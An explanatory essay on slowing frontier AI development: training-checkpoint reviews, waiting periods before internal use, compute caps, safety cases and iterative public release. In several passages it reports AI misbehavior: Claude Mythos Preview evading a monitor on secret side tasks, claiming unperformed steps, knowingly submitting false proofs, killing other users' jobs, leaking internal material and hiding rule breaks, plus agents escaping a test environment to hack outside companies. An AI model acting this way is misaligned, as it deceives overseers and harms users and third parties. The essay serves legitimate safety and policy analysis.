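Like the compute triggers in the companies' early safety frameworks, the code's trigger points determine when to test but don't limit how far a model may advance between tests. Each company also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. A signatory could choose a review at every doubling, or try to justify a single review at the end of pretraining. The lighter evaluations needn't meet the code's standards for full ones, so passing a lighter one wouldn't be enough to make a checkpoint a new reference model.

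### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

The most detailed public account of reviewing an unfinished model is about Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff could previously use a new snapshot (the company's word for a checkpoint) as soon as it appeared ready in tests during training. Early signs suggested this model would be a large step up from its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, so for the first time Anthropic kept the earliest usable version out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours while a small group tested its alignment.

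The group ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. It put the model through simulated scenarios and repeated them while suppressing the model's internal signs that it suspected a test. It checked whether the model was hiding dangerous abilities and replayed a week of real coding requests from Anthropic's staff. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights.

The model refused to steal the weights, even under pressure, and the group found no sign of consistent hidden goals. But the model was better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without alerting a monitor. It also sometimes claimed to have carried out steps that it hadn't, or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. The group recommended going ahead, and on February 24, 2026, Anthropic made the model available to its staff.

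The review missed the most worrying behavior, which appeared only in later internal use. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation job, and it shut down all similar jobs for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it posted internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. In a few cases, it broke a rule and then tried to hide the fact. Anthropic admits it didn't know how risky these versions were when it first gave staff access to them.

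Anthropic gives several reasons for the failure. The 24-hour limit led the testers to focus on the most blatant faults, and a small group couldn't try the model in as many settings as the whole staff would. Anthropic also had difficulty making its automated tests imitate long work sessions convincingly.

Some of the faults were also very rare. Attempts to cover up a broken rule occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. At a rate of one in 100,000, a reviewer who checked 10,000 transcripts would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one case, and would need about 300,000 transcripts for a 95% chance. A longer review would be more likely to catch rare faults, but it would still miss behavior that arises only in settings the tests don't reproduce.

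The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls the review an important detail that others had overlooked. Anthropic still thinks the review was worthwhile and promised to repeat it for future models, with rehearsals on earlier snapshots and more tests inside the tools its staff actually use. Neither the Mythos 5 card nor Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists a section on such a review in its table of contents, though Anthropic may have held one.

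### How often a review has changed or stopped a run

No developer has publicly reported stopping a frontier training run because of a scheduled checkpoint review. The closest case is OpenAI's pause in July, but an accident prompted it.

There is better evidence of developers changing course. Anthropic adjusted the training of Mythos Preview at several points. After seeing how early versions behaved in internal use, it added reinforcement learning tasks that penalized the model for giving itself extra permissions, deleting things destructively or going beyond what the user had asked. The final version behaved much better, though Anthropic doesn't claim the problem is gone. Staff discovered the need for these changes while using the model for real work, after the 24-hour review had approved it.

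System cards are a poor guide to how often models fail reviews during training. Anthropic takes snapshots throughout training, but unless it states otherwise, the results it publishes come from the final ones. If an earlier snapshot fails a test and the developer fixes the fault, readers may see only the later pass. The lack of reported stopped runs could therefore mean that reviewers have found only faults that further training could fix, that companies keep their failures private, or that no result would have been bad enough to make them stop. Outsiders could better tell these explanations apart if developers published a log of every review, with the snapshot's effective compute, its test scores and the decision that followed. The log would be especially useful if the developer had stated before the run which results would make it stop.

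## Waiting periods before a new model helps build the next one

After training a model, a developer has to decide how soon staff may use it to build the next one. A more capable model writes better code and runs more experiments without help, so research speeds up. The next model then arrives sooner, or on schedule with a larger gain in capability, and speeds up research again. A waiting period slows this feedback loop by keeping the newest model out of capability research for a set time, while research continues with an older model.

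### How strong the feedback is

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR found a two-fold speed-up at Anthropic compared with March 2024 to October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

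Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of this kind as a warning sign. It defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), thinks Anthropic has already met it.

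How much of the acceleration comes from AI is in dispute. METR attributes 80% to it, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and Tadepalli counts that separately, using this formula:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

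Labor here includes work by both people and AI. To double its progress through labor alone, a company needs about 3.5 times as much labor. If it also doubles its research compute, it needs only twice the labor. A waiting period restricts only the AI part of labor, so if Tadepalli is right, a limit on research compute would reduce the acceleration more.

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei's proposed law would impose a 60-to-90-day wait on frontier models "with significantly greater capabilities," and a government agency could later lengthen the wait substantially. He compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

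Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period on itself. It applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". During that time, staff can't use the new model for research aimed at making future models more capable, but can still use it for safety research or product work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the waiting period could get longer over time.

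"Significantly greater" must mean greater than some reference model by some amount, so the proposed law needs a step threshold. Amodei's description of the waiting period doesn't give one. The wording of Anthropic's trial could cover even a slight gain, but it doesn't specify whether the frontier means Anthropic's own best model or the industry's.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives a more detailed design that does specify a reference model. A new model has to wait if it is substantially more capable than the last model that completed a wait. Suppose the threshold is five points on a capability index, and a company trains models that score 4, 8 and 12 points above that reference. Staff may use the first immediately. The second has to wait, and then becomes the new reference. Staff may use the third immediately, because it is only four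 points above the second. If the rule compared each model with the one trained just before it, none of the three would have to wait.

A threshold like this limits how much the model doing the research can improve without a wait, but it doesn't limit the size of a capability step. The wait is the same for a model that is 50 points better as for one that is six points better. A regulator could fix this by requiring a longer wait for a larger step, such as ten days for every five points.

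In annawang's design, the wait starts at 10 days and might rise to 90. The developer files a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. Until the wait ends, staff may use that checkpoint only for safety testing, though the developer may keep training it. A ban on further training would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and it would build up an overhang of unused algorithms. An auditor could release a checkpoint early in an emergency, such as when the developer needs a repaired model to stop a harmful one.

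The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview was in effect a very short waiting period, and it missed faults that appeared only when the whole staff used the model for real work. Even a long waiting period could miss such faults if staff can use the model only for testing. Anthropic's 14-day version permits more kinds of use, but someone has to judge which work counts as capability research.

### How much time a wait buys

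Suppose each new model takes eight months of research at today's speed and doubles the speed of research once staff may use it. The table compares the models' arrival dates with and without a two-month wait.

| Model | Month of arrival, no wait | Month of arrival, two-month wait | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| 3 | 14 | 16 | 2 |
| 4 | 15 | 18 | 3 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 19 | 3.5 |
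| 6 | 15.75 | 20 | 4.25 |

After model 1 arrives, the company works for two months at the old speed and three at the new one, so model 2 is only a month late. The delay is shorter than the wait because the company keeps making progress with its old model. But each late model makes the next one later, and by model 4 the total delay is longer than the wait. The gap between the company's newest model and the one its researchers use also grows. In month 19, the company has just finished model 5, but its researchers are still using model 3.

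Without a wait, the example has an endless series of models arriving before month 16, which is impossible. With a wait, only models that already exist can affect the speed of research over the next two months. This keeps progress from running away within that time, much as a control rod keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

The AI Futures Project's computer model of AI development shows a similar pattern. Lifland reports that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. It would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work, which comes later, by about 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic's 14-day wait stayed in force throughout the acceleration, it would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four.

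These figures are medians of wide distributions. The longer wait is also assumed to start in January 2027 and to apply to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. A law that covered only "significantly" better models would probably cause less delay. Lifland welcomes the idea but wants a longer wait.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same computer model to estimate how long waiting periods would delay superintelligence. They estimated a delay of 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. They explain that the delays are limited because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one. Both sets of estimates come from the same computer model, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. All of the estimates are far short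 of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing could provide.

The mathematician Olle Häggström calls Anthropic's promise of 14-day waits "lame." In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that the dangerous stretch of self-improvement lasts six more generations of Claude, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

A fixed wait matters most if progress is fast, because more models then arrive during each wait. The AI Futures Project considers this a political advantage, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself may accept a rule they expect to change little.

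### Why a pause in pretraining delays so little

Anthropic's other measure is to put off its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Amodei calls this very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland reports that it would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

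The delay is so small because the rest of the research continues. Suppose the training run would have taken 160 days, and the company's algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. After a six-week wait, each operation on the same chips accomplishes about 1.3 times as much. The run then reaches the planned effective compute in 123 days, and the model arrives only five days late. If efficiency only triples each year, the run takes 141 days and the model is 23 days late. During the wait, the chips can run experiments or do more reinforcement learning on existing models.

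The pause also happens only once, while a waiting period applies to each successive model. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and planned to use its chips for later training anyway. Still, six weeks of work on security and alignment can be valuable even if the pause barely changes when superintelligence arrives.

A pause would delay progress much more if it covered small-scale capability research as well as frontier training runs, a distinction the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving draws in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center and a new member of OpenAI's board, spoke as a private citizen in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). He said companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their weights and research secrets. Otherwise,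 he argued, China could steal a superintelligence midway through its development, and US companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

### A lag, a freeze or a cap on research compute

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and his colleague Romeo Dean compare three ways to slow the feedback loop. One is a waiting period, which they call a lag. Under a lag, researchers may use only models of at least a certain age, or newer models that are no more capable than those. Under a freeze, they may not use any model above a fixed capability level. A compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that goes to capability research.

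The next table applies these rules to the earlier example. Under the freeze, researchers can use model 1 but nothing stronger. The cap halves the speed of research. By Tadepalli's formula, halving the speed with labor unchanged requires cutting research compute to about a fifth of its previous level, for example from 64% of the company's total compute to 14%.

| Model | Delay with two-month lag | Delay with nine-month lag | Delay with freeze | Delay with half-speed cap |
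|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 months | 0 months | 0 months | 8 months |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.5 | 2 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 9.5 | 5 | 15 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 11.25 | 8.5 | 15.5 |
| 6 | 4.25 | 13 | 12.25 | 15.75 |

The cap causes the longest delay, but half of it comes before model 1. If the later models are the dangerous ones, the time between models 4 and 6 may matter more. It is three weeks with no rule, six weeks with the cap, two months with the short lag, just over four months with the long lag and eight months with the freeze. In the AI Futures Project's modeling, a nine-month lag likewise allows faster progress than limits on compute do at low capability levels, and slower progress at high ones.

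Lifland and Dean consider caps about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better. Ideally, they would combine a cap with a lag or freeze, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag or freeze has more effect later. They think the difference is small enough that advocates should push for whichever is more feasible.

Lags and freezes also postpone the time when a model can sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. The public might also get to use a new model before the company's own researchers do, which would give society more time to react. But auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research. Staff could also run the forbidden model on hardware that no one monitors, as Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, so auditors would need to know how the company uses its chips.

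Compute caps have definitional problems too. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but they admit that many cases are borderline. Safety research can also make models more capable. When the AI Futures Project modeled a company that spent 25% of its compute on published safety research and 5% on capabilities, it assumed that the safety research would help capabilities as much as spending another 5% on them directly.

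A cap on the share of compute used for research also weakens as the company buys more chips. If total compute doubles every year, a company that cuts its research share from 64% to 16% is back to its original amount of research compute in two years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) describes a model in which halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. On that model, a cap on the share delays progress once, while a cap on the absolute amount slows it for as long as the cap lasts. However, the model rules out runaway progress from software alone, which is the danger waiting periods are meant to address.

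How the company uses the compute it frees up may matter as much as the delay. The economist Li Gan modeled this in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), in which a company divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the initial danger was lower. Both results were within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research. They depend on Gan's assumption about how much safety research reduces the danger, which no one has measured.

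IFP, a think tank, proposes a conditional version of reallocation. Regulators would decide beforehand which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. A company that passed that level would have incentives to move resources from that research into wider use of AI or into other goals. This avoids slowing down before it is necessary, but someone has to notice in time that the company has passed the level.

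### Whether to require a safety case first

These rules all apply whether or not a particular model is dangerous. The main alternative is to judge each model before staff may use it. According to Lifland and Dean, Evan Hubinger prefers blocking internal deployment to moving compute away from capability research, and mostly has in mind a system in which risk assessments determine what to block. Internal use is a natural place to intervene because, as Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, many of the benefits and risks of the most advanced systems will arise there first.

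In one version of this approach, the company has to present a safety case, an argument that the model won't cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors aren't convinced, the company has to stop until it has dealt with their concerns.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project called risk limits enforced by outside assessors its best guess at the ideal system. A fixed compute share provides most of its extra time early in the acceleration, when time is less valuable. Assessors could also require specific repairs. For example, if a company catches a model trying to pass its own goals to its successor, withdrawing that model does more good than slowing everything down.

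If three companies each ran the group's example limit of a 1% risk per month, they would together have about a 42% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within 18 months. That is alarming, but it is lower than the 75% chance of AI takeover that the group gave in its example for development at full speed.

By November the group was arguing against relying on safety cases for now. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) gives two main reasons. First, deployment isn't the only danger, since a thief could steal algorithms or weights that the company never used. Waiting until a model is dangerous before slowing down may also leave too little time to stop. Second, nobody knows how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Under commercial pressure, auditors might then approve dangerous models, and companies would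 carry on as before with official approval.

Westover adds that auditors could favor some companies, and that a promise to stop later is less convincing to rivals than stopping now. The rule might also discourage companies from running tests in which a model could misbehave. Or it could cause a pause so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first.

The objection about evidence is hard to answer, and it resembles the problem with the milestones in OpenAI's plan. But a fixed wait has the opposite fault, because it ends on schedule even if the tests have found something alarming. Amodei's outline covers both cases by combining the wait with government power to block dangerous models. Lifland also supports that power but has more confidence in compute caps.

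Westover would begin with a stopgap that doesn't require judging a model's safety, such as a six-month lag, a ban on using models made after January 2026 for AI research, or a cap on research compute at 10% of the company's total at the end of 2026. Researchers could use the time to develop better ways of assessing risk.

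## Releasing models to the public in small steps

Public release is a developer's last chance to keep a capability step small. OpenAI is the best-known advocate of iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of modestly better models so that developers and society can learn from each one.

Releasing a model to millions of people is supposed to reveal failures that the tests missed, so that the developer can fix them before releasing the next one. The time between releases is also supposed to let schools, employers and governments get used to the model and adjust their rules. Small steps should help with both, because a slightly better model brings fewer new failures at once and makes fewer rules obsolete.

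Public use can reveal faults that are too rare for tests to catch. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations will almost certainly miss it. A public product that handles 100 million conversations a day produces about 100 such answers daily, though the developer learns of them only if users complain or monitoring detects them.

### The staged release of GPT-2

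OpenAI first tried a staged release with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. The company worried that people would use the model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text, so it released four versions over nine months, from smallest to largest. Four research institutions studied how people might misuse the model, how biased it was and how easily its text could be detected. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes the staged release as a way to gain time to analyze risks and benefits as the models grew.

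The table shows the four releases, with scores from a Cornell University survey on how credible people found each version's writing.

| Release (2019) | Parameters | Size relative to previous version | Credibility (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | | |
| May | 355 million | 2.9× | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 2.2× | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 2.0× | 6.91 |

OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, which announced the final version of the model, reported no strong evidence of misuse so far but found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognized about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company considered too low a rate for the detector to be used alone. OpenAI also called for standards for studying bias and admitted that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

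The lack of observed misuse is weak evidence that the staging worked. GPT-2's writing was often incoherent, and OpenAI expected more misuse once such models became reliable. Holding back the largest version also gave limited protection. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that by August more than five groups had told the company they had replicated GPT-2, and that the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, partly to give later developers an example of a complete staged release. Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual process but told MIT Technology Review that he doubted it needed so much fanfare.

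One of OpenAI's reasons for releasing the largest version of GPT-2 was that it was only slightly more convincing than the one before. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an August 2025 article, warns about this kind of reasoning. OpenAI had just released gpt-oss, its first open-weight models since GPT-2, after concluding that they might add only marginally to the biological capabilities of existing open models. A series of such releases could end with a model that can guide someone through starting a pandemic, and nobody can recall published weights. OpenAI says developers who share weights should consider how a malicious user could modify them. That makes each review stricter, but small increases can still add up unless reviewers also compare the model with a much older one.

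### OpenAI's policy since 2023

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) made gradual release a general policy. OpenAI wanted to deploy less powerful systems first so that society would face fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right." A gradual transition would also let people experience AI's benefits and drawbacks, and give governments time to regulate it. OpenAI added that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast the computation used to create new models grows.

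OpenAI restated the policy in March 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in a sudden leap, so it had treated weak models such as GPT-2 with "outsized caution." It now expected a continuous series of better systems, and believed the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one. This reasoning assumes that the steps will stay small but does not require them to, as a step limit would.

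Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to this account of GPT-2. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports his view that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment. According to Fortune (2025), he also thought the statement nudged OpenAI toward releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The statement does allow for more caution if the risks become unacceptable. OpenAI could then restrict a model to trusted users or release only tools the model had developed.

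By 2026, OpenAI was applying the same idea before public release. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that worked on its own for long periods and, during limited internal use, got around restrictions in ways the company's tests hadn't anticipated. OpenAI withdrew the model from staff, used the failures to build new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The company presented this as a success for iterative deployment, but it also shows that a company can find serious faults in real use without releasing a model to the public.

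OpenAI published that account on July 20, one day before it disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. On November 18, Altman defended iterative deployment again and called the break-ins part of the learning process, though the hacked companies hadn't agreed to take part in it. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, which cited the *New York Times*, he argued that the only known way to make AI safe is to confront reality. But the agents had escaped from a test environment, so the break-ins provide little evidence about the value of public release.

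### What public use can teach

Public use is particularly good at revealing misuse and jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training, because a developer's staff can't think of everything that millions of strangers will try. Once a jailbreak circulates online, the developer can add it to the tests for the next model. Release can also reveal effects on users that build up over weeks of conversation, such as emotional dependence, which a short test would miss.

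Users discovered several flaws this way in 2025. In April, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users found that it flattered them excessively. In August, the company launched GPT-5 with a router, a program that decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model answers. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that the router failed immediately and that OpenAI restored paying users' access to earlier models.

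The same month, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the passages and called them erroneous, according to Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*. Anyone who read the guidelines critically before release could have found this fault. Reuters also reported that a Meta chatbot had invited a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man to New York, and that he fell on the way and later died. When developers rely on public release to discover faults, users can be harmed before the faults are found.

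The developer also has to be able to act on what it learns. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update because the model ran on the company's own servers. A developer can't do that with weights that people have downloaded. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. The paper also notes that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

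### What ordinary use doesn't reveal

More users don't help much if the situation that triggers a fault almost never arises. The expected number of visible failures is:

failures = N × q × m

Here N is the number of conversations, q is the share that create the triggering situation, and m is the chance that the model misbehaves in it. Suppose a model would sabotage its developer half the time if it got a realistic opportunity to escape control, but only one conversation in ten billion gives it that opportunity. In a month with three billion conversations, the expected number of failures is 0.15, and there is an 86% chance of seeing none. The model would look safe because people mostly made ordinary requests that gave it no opportunity to escape.

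Situations like this could become common once companies give a later model more authority. Small capability steps wouldn't prevent this, because the change is in how people use the model. OpenAI conceded in a 2025 statement that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for future ones.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that a staged release may not reveal every use of a model, and suggests that a neutral third party choose the early testers. Testers chosen by the developer might fear losing access if they published unflattering results. A neutral third party could also choose testers who would use the model in ways its developer wouldn't, but it still couldn't safely test the model by giving it a real opportunity to seize power.

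### Whether frequent releases feed a race

Each release shows competitors what is possible and gives them a new model to beat. GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. After another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* in The Decoder. Obsolete argues that ChatGPT in effect created the industry whose companies now rush to outdo one another.

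These figures show fierce competition, but they don't show that small releases caused it. Investment and the number of capable companies were growing at the same time, and one large release could spur rivals to compete more than several small ones would.

OpenAI's reply in 2023 was based on overhang. The company wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many of its staff thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. If AGI arrived early, developers would have fewer spare chips with which to speed up suddenly, and coordination might be easier. This argument supports starting early, but a company could start early and still release models rarely.

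OpenAI also said that the acceleration of an unsafe race might lead it to change its release plans significantly. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that Altman said in September 2026 that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he accepted the shift would have a downside.

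### Whether society adapts in time

Adaptation depends on the speed of progress at least as much as on the size of the steps. If a new model takes the lead every seven weeks, and a law takes 18 months to pass and come into force, about 11 models will have led in the meantime. Halving each step and releasing models twice as often wouldn't give lawmakers any more time.

Defenders answer that institutions adapt only once people have used the technology. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that firsthand experience had drawn more people into the debate about AI. Transformer agrees that the releases of GPT-4, o1 and o3 mostly had this effect.

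Slow adoption may also provide some protection. In an August 2026 interview, Altman said he had expected GPT-4 to disrupt the software industry much faster than it did. People kept buying from the same companies and working in familiar ways, and he was somewhat glad because this would make the transition smoother (凤凰网, *OpenAI创始人最新万字访谈实录*, 2026). But slow adoption helps only with changes that institutions have to adopt, and a criminal can use AI to attack a hospital without waiting for the hospital to reorganize.

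OpenAI seems to accept that small releases may not be enough. In its 2026 plan, *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI wants the world to be able to coordinate on slowing frontier development when necessary, so that society's defenses and safety research can keep up.

### How GPT-5's large gain came to look small

Small steps can also make people underestimate how far AI has come. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, many commentators called it a disappointment and concluded that progress was slowing. Epoch AI found dramatic improvements both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

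Few tests can measure GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 together, because those that GPT-3 could partly solve are now too easy. Epoch therefore chose tests that were prominent in each period, especially those the earlier model had struggled with. It calls the method naive and the choice of tests subjective. METR's time horizon covers all three models, and it grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

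The next table uses scores from Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, two pages in its database of models.

| Measure | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-5, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 122 | 150 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 36% | 86% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 1% | 91% |
| METR time horizon | 5 minutes 22 seconds | 3 hours 23 minutes |

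These time horizons imply a 38-fold gain. That is more than in Epoch's original comparison because the figure for GPT-5 at launch was only 2 hours 17 minutes. For GPQA Diamond, the original comparison used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 31%.

Most users did not get the whole gain at once, because OpenAI had released other models in between. Epoch AI gives those models' scores on its public index, which uses a different scale from Anthropic's version.

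| Model | Release | Score | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 122 | |
| GPT-4o (updated version) | November 2024 | 129 | 7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 14 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3 |

Someone who moved from o3 to GPT-5 saw a gain of three of the 28 points, and the uncertainty ranges for those two models overlap. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that more frequent releases explain the disappointment better than a slowdown does. Epoch AI calculates that the index had in fact been rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

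The misreading reached the US government. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong." A year earlier, Leicht (2024) had warned in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* that a plateau could make policymakers complacent just before progress sped up again. The complacency after GPT-5 came even though progress had not plateaued.

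Obsolete concludes that iterative deployment may be inherently flawed as a safety strategy, because the public soon dismisses small improvements. But OpenAI's choice of name and the faulty launch also contributed to this reaction. Transformer suggests that calling o3 "GPT-5" might have avoided the confusion. Developers could also publish each new model's scores beside those of a model from two years earlier, which would show the total gain without requiring a larger step between releases.

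### A growing lead inside the company

A company can release models to the public in small steps while its research advances in larger ones. OpenAI had already trained the largest GPT-2 when it released the smallest, and Obsolete notes that the company already had a far more capable model when it launched ChatGPT. Obsolete argues that a company that automated AI research would have a strong incentive to keep the breakthrough secret and use it to extend its lead.

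Defenders can reply that holding back a dangerous model is responsible, and that a company can still tell the public what the model can do. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that an unreleased model had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry, and in July it described the same model's misbehavior. Such announcements give society some warning, but people can't find jailbreaks in a model they can't use, and the company decides what to disclose.

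A limit on public releases can even create a hidden lead of internal models over public ones. Suppose a company's best internal model gains five index points a quarter, but a rule allows its public models to gain only three. After two years, the internal model is 16 points ahead, a wider gap than the one between GPT-4o and o1. If the rule then lapsed, the company could release the internal model and make the 16-point jump all at once.

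## Changes in who can use a model versus changes in what it can do

A release can add a new capability (a capability step) or change who can use an existing one, at what price and with what restrictions (an access step). Developers often do both on the same day, which makes the two easy to confuse, but either can happen without the other.

| | Small access step | Large access step |
|---|---|---|
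| Small capability step | Anthropic offers Claude Mythos Preview to about 150 more organizations (2026) | ChatGPT (2022); GPT-5 for free users (2025) |
| Large capability step | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) |

Fable 5.2 is in the last cell because Anthropic opened it to the general public at launch and it did far better than its predecessor on many tests. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

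### ChatGPT and an older model

The launch of ChatGPT is the best-known example of a change in who can use a model. OpenAI (2022) released it as a free research preview and said it came from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, recalls that outside developers had been able to build products on the same basic models for almost a year. His colleague John Schulman adds that ChatGPT's raw ability on standard benchmarks differed little from that of those models, but that it was easier to access and use.

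ChatGPT gained its first million users in as little as five days. The Swiss bank UBS estimated that it had more than 100 million monthly users after just over two months (Fortune, 2023).

ChatGPT was somewhat more capable than the model before it. The team had added some conversations to the training data, which turned out to help a lot. But benchmark scores would have barely reflected the change, so ChatGPT would have easily passed a limit based on them.

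### GPT-5 and the free users

Before August 2025, most people who used ChatGPT without paying had never tried a reasoning model, though they could choose one from a menu, within limits. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) announced that all users would get the new system, whose router decided when to use a reasoning model, so people could use one without knowing that such models existed.

Within days, Altman published figures on the effect, which Willison (2025) reproduces. The share of people using a reasoning model on a given day rose from less than 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan. Some of these users may only have been curious about a new product. Still, Fast Company (2025) takes the low starting figures as a sign that large numbers of people weren't using AI to its fullest extent.

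GPT-5 scored only three points above o3 on Epoch AI's public index. Someone switching from GPT-4o, which scored 129, gained up to 21 points when GPT-5 used reasoning. So widening access can give the people it reaches a much more capable model, even when the best available model has hardly improved.

Access can also shrink. OpenAI cut off GPT-4o and other older models when it launched GPT-5. Platformer reports that this set off the largest user backlash in the company's history. OpenAI then reversed many of its decisions.

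### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview was a large step up in capability, and Anthropic let few people outside the company use it. Anthropic found that its models' index scores rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast after a recent break in the trend as before it, depending on which earlier model marked the break. Mythos Preview's own score is also uncertain, because few tests are hard enough to measure it precisely. In an outside test, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights behind an unpublished machine learning project, while Claude Opus 4.6 found two.

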